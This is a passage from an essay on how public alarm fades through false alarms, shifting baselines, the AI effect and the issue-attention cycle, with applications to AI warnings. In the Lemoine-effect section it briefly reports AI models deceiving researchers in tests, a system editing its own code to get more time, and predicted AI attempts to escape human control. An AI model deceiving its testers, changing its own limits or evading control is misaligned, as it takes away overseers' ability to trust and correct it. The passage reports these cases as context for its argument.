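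Financial markets have far better records, but their warning signals are inconsistent. According to Scheffer and colleagues' 2009 review, prices become more volatile before some large market moves and unusually calm before others. Traders also exploit any reliable pattern they find, which tends to remove it.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, measured the pressures he thought cause unrest, instead of looking for changes in fluctuations. He recalls that his results for the United States scared him. When the journal Nature asked several scientists in early 2010 for forecasts of the coming decade, he predicted "growing instability" in the United States and western Europe.

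Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain the model behind this. Its Political Stress Indicator is the product of three quantities:

- **Popular distress** rises when wages fall relative to economic output per person, and when more of the population lives in cities or is in its twenties.
- **Competition among elites** rises when more members of the elite compete for each government post, and when their average income falls relative to output per person.
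- **State weakness** is the national debt as a share of output, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

The model multiplies these three quantities, so a 20% rise in each raises the indicator by 73%. Violent unrest in major Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years when Turchin made his forecast, so he was not simply extending a trend.

Turchin and Korotayev later concluded that the forecast had been accurate, based on a database of riots and anti-government demonstrations. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010 and also increased sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, so the result does not depend on the pandemic or the protests after George Floyd's death in 2020.

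This verdict was easy to reach because the forecast was vague. It predicted "growing instability" without giving a probability or a level of unrest that would count as failure. In the United States, demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the late 1960s. A reader who expected a return to that kind of violence might have judged the forecast less successful. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, find the same weakness in other work on the theory. Of 35 publications, only two set out to test it, and one was Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of their own forecast. Most of those that applied the theory reported a good fit without saying what a poor one would have looked like.

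Base rates also weaken the result. Unrest was unusually rare in 2010, so it had more room to rise than to fall. American political violence had also peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so anyone could have predicted a peak around 2020 by adding 50 years, without any data on wages, elites or debt. Turchin and Korotayev left the 50-year cycle out of their model and advise against forecasting by counting years, but we can't tell from the outcome which method was better. Suppose the theory implied a 90% chance of rising unrest and a sceptic would have said 50%. Someone who gave the theory a 50% chance of being right should then raise that to only 64% after seeing unrest rise.

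A tenfold increase is more impressive than a small one, but the forecast had not specified a size. Turchin and Korotayev compared their database with an independent one and found similar trends, but the comparison ended in 2010, before the increase they wanted to measure. They also had no full model for France, Italy or Spain. Unrest may have risen there because of the same long-term pressures, or because all these countries had just been through a financial crisis.

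### From a signal to a date

Even a genuine signal leaves the date of a change very uncertain. Suppose the correlation between successive observations has risen steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over 40 years. At that rate it would reach 1, the point of sudden change, in another ten years. But an estimate of 0.9 based on 50 observations has a margin of error of about 0.12. If the true value were 0.8, the rise would have been slower and the remaining time would be about 27 years. If it were 0.96, the remaining time would be less than four years. The rise might also stop before reaching 1.

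The 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues adds that shocks often tip a system well before it reaches the threshold, so the moment of change is hard to predict even when the trend is real. Dakos and colleagues note that the effects can also appear long after the threshold is crossed. For example, a rainforest could pass its tipping point decades before most of the trees die.

Turchin and Korotayev accept a similar limit. They compare revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly but the trigger may be impossible to predict. They estimate that unstable periods typically last 10 to 15 years. Their method might identify a dangerous decade, but not the year in which a crisis will begin, and it gives little idea of what the crisis will be like. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos discuss a study of 168 historical crises that found no typical one.

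Slower recovery from shocks is least useful as a warning sign when conditions change quickly, as they might after a powerful new technology arrives. Trends in what AI can do are a separate kind of evidence, because they don't measure how well a society recovers from shocks. If good records show that recovery is slowing, a government would have reason to build up reserves and prepare for a shock, but it would have little basis for predicting the year a sudden change will come.

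## Whether false alarms make people stop listening

A government that acts on uncertain evidence will sometimes prepare for a shock that never comes. Officials often fear that people will then ignore the next warning, a response psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

The hypothesis is that false alarms from a source make people respond less to its next warning, even if that warning is just as well founded. It concerns only trust in that source. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers stopped believing the boy, but they did not conclude that wolves were harmless or that nobody else could spot one.

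People can learn different things from a false alarm. They may learn roughly how often the source is right, which need not change what they do. About three in four American tornado warnings are false, but a family that knows this may still decide to shelter in the basement for ten minutes. Other people may decide that the source is careless or dishonest, and then even a well-explained warning may not persuade them. The lesson may also differ between someone who drove inland for nothing and a neighbour who stayed at home.

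### Experiments with false alarms

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) reported laboratory experiments in which volunteers were threatened with an electric shock. In one version, three successive warnings came before the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then added time pressure to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on behaviour. Someone who is less frightened after a false alarm can still take cover, so a fall in fear alone would not put anybody in danger. The volunteers had only the experimenter to rely on for information, whereas people who hear a storm warning can look out of the window or turn on the television.

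*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which students decided when to salt a town's roads in winter. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. On each of 60 nights, students saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money when the chance of frost was above 20%. The computer advised salting when the chance of frost was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Some students also saw the probability of frost.

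The table shows how much each kind of advice changed the students' decisions. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students who saw the advice agreed with it no more often than students who never saw it.

| Threshold for advice | Share of warnings that were false | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
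| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The advice with the most false alarms had little influence, as the hypothesis predicts. But the advice with the fewest false alarms had no influence, perhaps because it missed most of the freezing nights. Yet students gave that advice the highest average trust rating, so how much people say they trust advice can be a poor predictor of whether they follow it.

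Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters could get people to follow their advice again by raising the threshold for giving it. In this experiment, raising it from 20% to 30% made no significant difference. Telling students the probability helped more. Among those who received advice at the 20% threshold, it reduced the average expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991, where the lowest possible was $920. But the false alarm rates only ranged from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a source that was nearly always wrong.

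Probabilities can also discourage people from acting. In an earlier version of the task, students who saw that the chance of frost was between 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice.

A larger experiment tested whether the effect of false alarms lasts. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2023), Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel asked 2,000 people in Britain how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection against extreme weather in each of ten seasons. In the first nine seasons, about 57% of the warnings one group received were false, compared with 28% in the control group. Both groups received accurate forecasts in the tenth season. After a warning, the group with more false alarms offered 305 points on average and the control group offered 330.

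The difference was 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in the last three, so the effect did not fade. False alarms did not change what people paid when no warning came, so people seem to have learned to discount the forecaster's warnings but not the reassurances.

The group with more false alarms discounted the warnings much less than the record justified. Over the first nine seasons, the chance of extreme weather after a warning was about 43% for that group and 72% for the control group. Someone who paid in proportion to the risk would have offered 40% less, but the group's offers were only 8% lower. One reason may be that every warning came with a stated probability of at least 60%, and people continued to pay more when that figure was higher.

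### Tornadoes and hurricanes

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from American tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of tornado warnings proved false. With other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in that share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They also concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. But they had no data on who took shelter, so areas with many false alarms might have had more casualties for some other reason that their model did not fully capture.

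Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 residents of 17 places within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had actually done. Where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. The ratio was above 50% in most of the places, but 65% of the residents thought false alarms were very rare in their area. Their impressions of how common false alarms were did not predict what they did. If this was a cry-wolf effect, it occurred without people knowing the rate. Only about 11% of the households contacted took part. Everyone in a place also shared the same ratio, so a few unusual places could have produced the result.

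*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study in the south-eastern United States, found no such link. It surveyed more than 4,000 residents, whose counties had an average false alarm ratio of about 87%, though the residents guessed 39%. Neither the real ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. About 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, and they reported more relief and gratitude than anger. People may not behave as they say they will. Nearly a third of those surveyed also lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, so the survey mostly compared counties with high false alarm ratios to counties with even higher ones.

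In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast before Hurricane Bertha, and again later that summer before Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter's team held with 271 residents of two coastal towns soon after Fran. About 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. The increase suggests that any cry-wolf effect was small, but Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left if Bertha had not been a false alarm. The residents' own reasons also point to a small effect. Of the 21% who said they would stay next time, only a few blamed false alarms, and the largest group thought their homes were safe. Most of them had stayed for both storms, so they had not made a wasted trip.

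The governor may still have lost credibility. Only 6% to 8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, while 15% to 18% named the Weather Channel. Dow concluded that people had kept evacuating but were relying more on their own judgement of the storm. Evacuation rates alone would not have shown this change.

### Why the results differ

The number of false alarms probably explains part of the difference. Bertha was one recent false alarm, while the students in the road experiment could see dozens. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for people who issue warnings, makes the same distinction. It adds that people usually respond as well as before if they understand why an alarm was false.

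South Carolinians could watch on television as the hurricanes turned north, so they knew why the evacuations had been unnecessary. By contrast, Trainor and colleagues point out that when a false tornado warning expires, nobody routinely tells the public that it was false or why. In Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam, the flood siren has gone off falsely many times. One resident told Nautilus "I just don't trust it anymore" and said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real.

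There is little evidence that explanations help. Before the false alarm experiment, LeClerc told students how the computer produced its advice and why following it would benefit them in the long run, but they still ignored the advice. Explaining each failure as it happened might have worked better, and is closer to what the briefing note recommends.

In the field studies, the clearest signs of harm from false alarms come from tornadoes, even though sheltering from a tornado is far less burdensome than leaving home for a hurricane. This does not fit neatly with what we might expect, which is that people tolerate false alarms better when precautions are easy. Differences in the number of alarms, and in how well people understood them, may have hidden any effect of the burden.

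Trust in the source can fall for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, discuss two recent cases in New Zealand. In June 2026 hundreds of people left the Wellington coast before a storm whose waves reached about 10 metres, but the damage was limited and critics called the evacuation an overreaction. Two months earlier, a mayor had refused to declare an emergency before a cyclone and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues call the result "institutional trust fatigue". A lower false alarm rate may not persuade people who reject a warning because of who issued it.

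Hospitals have a more severe problem, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Monitors in an intensive care unit can sound hundreds of times a day, mostly for reasons that need no treatment, and staff may respond slowly or turn the alarms down. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students frequent alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Later work by Bliss, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was.

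Rare public warnings may not have the same effect as hospital alarms. A nurse hears enough alarms in a single shift to learn that most are false, and has to leave one patient to check on another. The alarms also sound alike and come without an explanation. The counties in the south-eastern survey averaged only two or three tornado warnings a year, and residents could check each one against other news.

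### Have AI warners cried wolf?

After Matt Shumer's essay in February 2026, critics made the same complaint about AI. Chilson and Frazier compared the essay to Chicken Little's warning. Developments Today's *The Credibility Crisis* argued that the public was losing trust because the industry had repeatedly predicted imminent disruption that had not been confirmed. It gave no measurements of trust, and it acknowledged that coding tools had already affected employment among junior programmers. Shumer's essay received tens of millions of views, which suggests that the public has not stopped listening, although views don't show how many people believed it.

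Developments Today also said that warnings serve as marketing, because a technology that seems powerful enough to transform the world attracts investors and staff. But a company's interest in sales cannot explain warnings from people who leave. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon gave warnings as they resigned. Leaving a company does not remove every interest, since Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Warnings can also lead to costly regulation for the industry, though critics reply that large companies can afford rules that would shut out smaller ones.

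Warnings made for commercial reasons can be partly true. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse, calling it deadly. He exaggerated the danger, but overhead wires in New York were killing people.

People could still be less willing to listen if they suspect the motives of whoever is warning them. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 35% described a warning given without good cause, and some accused forecasters of lying. AI companies, unlike a public weather service, have products to sell, so they can expect at least as much suspicion. But people in the survey who defined false alarms this way were no less likely to take shelter.

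The cry-wolf research applies most directly when people can see that a warning has failed. A tornado warning covers a specific area and soon expires, but few prominent AI warnings have a comparable deadline. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a shorter statement compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither gave a date for a disaster. In the same year, Hinton predicted that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. Shumer's forecast that AI would work alone for days within a year runs until February 2027.

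Some AI warnings look more like separate alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might use it to produce deceptive material on a large scale. It released the full version nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Campaigners have also proposed strict controls on models above a certain size after companies had already released larger ones without a catastrophe. Many listeners may hear such a proposal as a forecast of disaster, although it is not one.

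The experiments suggest that if people who warn about AI have raised several distinct false alarms, the public will respond somewhat less to their later warnings, and that this effect could last. It would probably be larger if the false alarms were frequent and nobody explained them. It might not spread to other people who give warnings, since South Carolinians who doubted the governor still followed the hurricane news. But none of these studies asked people to judge dozens of researchers, campaigners and companies who all warn about similar dangers. The public may treat them as one source, in which case one person's failed prediction could discredit the rest.

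If people warning about AI have instead given one long-range warning that is still unresolved, there should be no cry-wolf effect yet, because the public hasn't seen whether the warning was right. The public could still lose interest through boredom or because other news competes for its attention, and a better record of accuracy would not restore that interest.

People decide for themselves what counts as a false alarm. The journalist Kevin Roose said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount AI safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. Few advocates had said that those particular systems would, but someone who thinks they did may react as if a real prediction had failed.

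People who issue warnings could reduce this confusion by giving a date and a probability. The road experiments suggest that people would make better use of such warnings, although a small probability may lead some to do nothing.

Fear of being accused of crying wolf can also keep people quiet. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened.

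## How gradual change comes to seem normal

People can also stop reacting to a danger when no warning has proved wrong, because they judge what is normal by their recent experience, which keeps changing. This effect is called a shifting baseline. If the baseline shifts quickly enough, conditions can change enormously while each year looks much like the last few.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noted in a short 1995 article that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from there. The next generation started work when there were fewer fish and took that smaller number as normal. If stocks halve during each of three successive careers, each generation sees a loss of half, although seven-eighths of the original fish are gone by the end.

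Pauly (2016), in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, illustrated how gradual change comes to seem normal with photographs of anglers in Key West, Florida, posing with their catches in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The anglers look equally pleased in all three, but the fish get much smaller. Loren McClenachan, who studied the photographs, estimated that the average trophy fish weighed about 20 kg in 1956 and 2.3 kg in 2007. But we can't tell from the photographs what size of fish the anglers considered normal. To measure that, researchers need some record of people's reactions.

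### Two billion posts

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) found such a record on Twitter for their paper *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected 2.18 billion posts from 12.8 million people in the continental United States, sent between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a post as about the weather if it contained a word from a list, and checked the method by reading 6,000 posts.

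For each county and each week of the year, the researchers used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed reference and calculated how far temperatures had departed from it over the previous 15 years. They could then test whether an unusually cold week prompted fewer posts in places that had recently had several cold years. They allowed for rain, cloud, humidity, the season and the number of Twitter users.

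In the coldest conditions, a week 3°C below the reference temperature at first prompted extra posts about the weather, but after more than five years of such weeks it no longer did. Interest in unusually hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although that estimate was less precise. The pattern suggested that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the weather of two to four years earlier.

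People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted to the cold, for instance by buying warmer coats, and it no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, when people had stopped remarking on the weather.

The posts cover less than three years, so the study mostly compares places with different histories and does not follow the same people as they get used to a change. Its results apply only to average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think floods, fires and storms may be harder to get used to. People who post less about the heat may still be just as worried about climate change, though a preliminary analysis found that belief in it was related to how warm a county was compared with its recent past.

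### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Suppose a quantity rises by b every year, and people take its average over the previous n years as normal. Those years are, on average, (n + 1)/2 years in the past, so the gap between the present and "normal" is:

b(n + 1)/2

This formula does not include the total change so far. If n is 5, people notice three years' worth of change, whether the rise has lasted ten years or a hundred. The table shows a quantity that was stable for a long time and then began to rise by 1 a year.

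| Year of the rise | Total change | "Normal" (average of the previous five years) | Change people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 47 | 3 |

If the rise stopped after year 10, the change people notice would fall to 2 the next year and to zero by year 15. Conditions would seem normal again, although none of the rise had been reversed.

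If people judge what is normal by the average temperature from two to eight years ago, with every year counted equally, they are in effect comparing today with five years ago. At a warming rate of 0.05°C a year, the present would seem only 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after a century of warming had added 5°C. Ordinary variation from year to year can easily hide a difference that small. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate simulations of the United States under very high emissions, an average of 26% of years in this century were cooler than people would have expected.

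Exponential growth is harder to overlook. A quantity that doubles every year is always about five times its average over the previous five years, so its growth should keep surprising people. Some measures of AI progress have grown exponentially, and that growth would not look ordinary against a five-year baseline, though it might against a much shorter one. Many users compare a new model only with the one it replaced, and a student who started university in autumn 2023 has never been an undergraduate without ChatGPT. Generations of AI users may be only two or three years apart, compared with decades for Pauly's generations of scientists.

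### Whether the lake froze

People may notice a slow change more easily if they see it as a series of yes-or-no events. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 Americans about a fictional town where people skated on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

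People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, even though only the other group had seen temperatures. The published version of the study, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference in perceived impact of 0.40 standard deviations. Records from five real lakes produced a similar result, although the researchers had picked lakes with especially strong trends.

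A second experiment suggested a reason. About 73% of people who saw a lake record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, and people who saw a shift rated the impact higher. But the researchers had generated both kinds of data from a gradual trend, so the shift was an illusion. They also found that a statistical model placed a break with more certainty in the lake data, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model assumed exactly one break, which ruled out gradual change.

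Someone who wants people to notice a slow change could therefore report how often it crosses a line that matters to them, for example by giving the number of days too hot for outdoor work. Showing the underlying trend as well would be more honest, since part of the extra impact comes from an illusion. But the participants saw 80 years of data in about two minutes. People who live beside a lake that no longer freezes may get used to that too, a question Liu and colleagues leave for future research.

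An AI benchmark score that rises a few points with each model is like the temperature graph. Whether a machine can pass for a person is a yes-or-no question, more like the lake. AI systems have crossed several thresholds of this second kind in the past two years, but people can decide afterwards that a threshold never mattered much.

### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In *El Efecto IA y las dificultades del progreso tecnológico*, the Spanish blogger Alvy compares this to moving the goalposts, because people reclassify each achievement as mere automation. For example, many people considered chess a high point of human thought until IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They then called the machine's play brute-force calculation.

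The Turing test is a more recent case. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in a written conversation. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which nearly 500 people chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time and then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, but only 36% without those instructions.

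After the researchers announced the result in March 2025, much of the discussion was about what the Turing test measures. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, said the test increasingly measured "humanlikeness". *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (The Skeptic, 2026) called for a new benchmark. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that a system could pass by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

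In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they think critics demand perfection or revolutionary discoveries from machines, a standard hardly any human could meet. They suggest that people resist the conclusion partly because it threatens the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent.

People doubted the Turing test long before a machine passed it, so those doubts were not invented to explain away the result. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could in principle pass by looking up stored replies. The new results also support the doubters. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, 21% of the time. A test that can't separate those two is a poor measure of intelligence. The result still matters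 because it shows that people often can't tell when they are chatting with a machine, which is useful to fraudsters however intelligent the machine is.

There is some experimental evidence that news about AI changes what people value. Stanford's business school describes a study in which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin asked about 800 people to read an article about either AI or trees. Those who read about AI then rated traits such as personality and morality as more essential to being human. This does not mean that they became less worried, since someone can see morality as essential to being human and still fear what machines will do. An article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, leaves open whether people will eventually get used to advances in AI.

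### A line that people named in advance

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is a good test of the AI effect because people had said beforehand how hard the problem would be for a machine. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that in 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called seven prize problems, including this one, "totally inaccessible to computers". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, had not expected a proof before 2050.

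Mathematicians reacted strongly. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, but Jonathan Keating of Oxford called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports that another Fields medallist, Hugo Duminil-Copin, had cried when he found 16 problems from his own area among OpenAI's October results.

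After the proof, some people also changed their standards for what counts as an achievement in mathematics. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a feat of engineering that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* proposed that mathematicians should get less credit for producing results and more for judging which results matter. Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof, which is 17 million lines of computer code.

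Cheng's standard predates this proof. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics. Few people can learn much from 17 million lines of code. But whether the proof is good mathematics is a separate question from what AI can now do. Even if the proof does little for human understanding, anyone who thought it was out of reach for machines has to reconsider.

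The proof also weakens an argument that Quattrociocchi and colleagues made earlier in 2026. They discounted AI's solutions to some open problems partly because those problems might have been obscure rather than deep, an objection that does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Their broader point, that success on particular tasks does not prove general intelligence, is still reasonable. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* likewise says AI's skill may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding.

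A calm reaction can also mean that someone expected the news. The blogger Zvi reported feeling only "a small lurch" in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, because earlier advances in mathematics had already changed his expectations. Someone who moves from 5% to 90% confidence over a year can move only ten more points when the event happens, and may look indifferent despite having changed their mind almost completely. But few people were so well prepared. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

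### The Lemoine effect

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names a more general problem after him. The most easily alarmed person is the first to raise a concern about AI, when the technology is still too weak to justify it, and others rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves, the concern is hard to raise again because people have learned to regard it as silly.

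Unlike the cry-wolf effect, the Lemoine effect would make people stop taking a subject seriously no matter who raises it. It would also make people less likely to heed a warning shot, a limited but visible harm that leads people to expect a larger one. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that as AI systems make slightly more competent attempts to escape human control, people will treat each attempt as old news until one succeeds. This is another shifting baseline, because each attempt seems like a minor change from the one before.

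Yudkowsky and Soares list several incidents that they think people would once have taken as warning signs. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived researchers during tests, and a system from the Japanese company Sakana tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. They say the world did nothing in response. But they also say these systems were not capable of major harm, so the lack of response does not show that people have become less concerned.

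Other cases suggest the opposite. The question Lemoine raised came back. In 2024, a group that included the philosopher David Chalmers published a report urging companies to take the welfare of AI systems seriously, and Anthropic started a research programme on the subject the next year. Jacob Coxon's warning in 2026 also reached a far larger audience than Jan Leike's similar one in 2024, which we would not expect if earlier warnings had made the subject stale.

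Researchers could test the idea directly with an experiment in which they tell half the participants about a minor incident and how experts dismissed it, then describe the same serious incident to everyone. If the Lemoine effect is real, people who heard about the minor incident should be less worried by the serious one. Without this kind of evidence, the effect is a plausible hypothesis supported by a few anecdotes.

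### Habituation or justified reassurance

Sometimes people are right to stop worrying. Before the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in 1978, critics warned that the procedure might produce children with severe abnormalities. Millions of healthy children have since been born through IVF, and although doctors know of some modestly higher risks, the worst fears were wrong. The alarm faded because these births taught people about the danger. In habituation, by contrast, people respond less only because they have met the same thing many times, even if it is as dangerous as ever.

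Habituation and reassurance from experience can look identical from outside, and habituated people may sincerely believe that experience has reassured them. In 1981 NASA's engineers found heat damage to a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The seals were not supposed to suffer such damage, but the shuttle had landed safely. Engineers found damaged seals after more flights, and managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. In January 1986 a seal failed on a cold morning and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the "normalization of deviance".

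The damaged seals were better evidence than the safe landings NASA's managers had counted, because the damage showed that the margin of safety was smaller than the designers had intended. With IVF, by contrast, doctors could examine the children and see directly whether the feared harm had occurred.

Moore and colleagues separated the two explanations by measuring people's mood as well as how much they talked about the weather. A similar check on AI would compare public attention with a separate record of harms and near misses. If people stop talking about chatbots that pass for humans, fraud figures would help show whether they are right to relax. If people lose interest in models that deceive their testers, it would be useful to know whether newer models deceive them more often or more skilfully.

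Even when people are right to feel reassured, the reassurance applies only to what they have tried. OpenAI's uneventful release of GPT-2 was a good reason to worry less about that model, but a much weaker reason to worry less about later models, which can write far more convincing text and carry out tasks on their own.

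## How attention moves on and people wait for one another

People can stop talking about a danger that still worries them. Other news may have taken over, or everyone around them may seem so calm that they would feel foolish raising the subject. The silence can end suddenly because they are still worried.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem is serious and nobody has solved it. He described five stages:

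1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event then makes people worried, and also confident that the country can fix the problem soon. Downs's example was the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from things they like. Drivers suffer from smog but don't want to give up their cars.
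4. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, or avoid a subject they find threatening. By then a newer problem is usually attracting attention.
5. In the post-problem stage, interest stays low but occasionally revives. Agencies from the years of alarm usually survive, so the problem still gets more attention and effort than it did at first.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, if many other people benefited from its causes, and if it no longer made exciting television. He expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than usual, because pollution is easy to see and affects nearly everyone.

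Downs relied on his own impressions of public opinion. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested for the cycle using official records. It counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Downs also seems to have been right that governments stay more active after the alarm than before it. Across five areas, including defence and welfare, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. By the paper's figures, changes to welfare organisations rose from about 1.0 a year before the peak in the 1960s to 2.0 a year afterwards. Transport was an exception, with changes falling from 2.2 a year to 1.8.

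Peters and Hogwood also used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of 12 policy areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public attention, and in four it peaked in the next decade. Judging an alarm only by how long people talked about it would therefore miss much of its effect.

Some issues do not follow the cycle. The economy is a perennial concern in the Gallup polls, and Peters and Hogwood point out that nobody could expect the Second World War to fade like a domestic issue. Other issues never reach the stage of alarm. Nisbet and Huge (2006) studied 25 years of American newspaper coverage of plant biotechnology, which caused far less controversy in the United States than elsewhere. Mass shootings bring the same issue back repeatedly. In a piece that Washington Monthly excerpted, the political scientist Danny Hayes described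 how coverage surges after each shooting and then falls unless something new happens. Researchers disagree about whether Canadian attention to nuclear energy and acid rain followed the cycle. Downs's stages describe a common pattern, but we can't use them to predict which issues will follow it or how long each stage will last.

### Losing attention without losing worry

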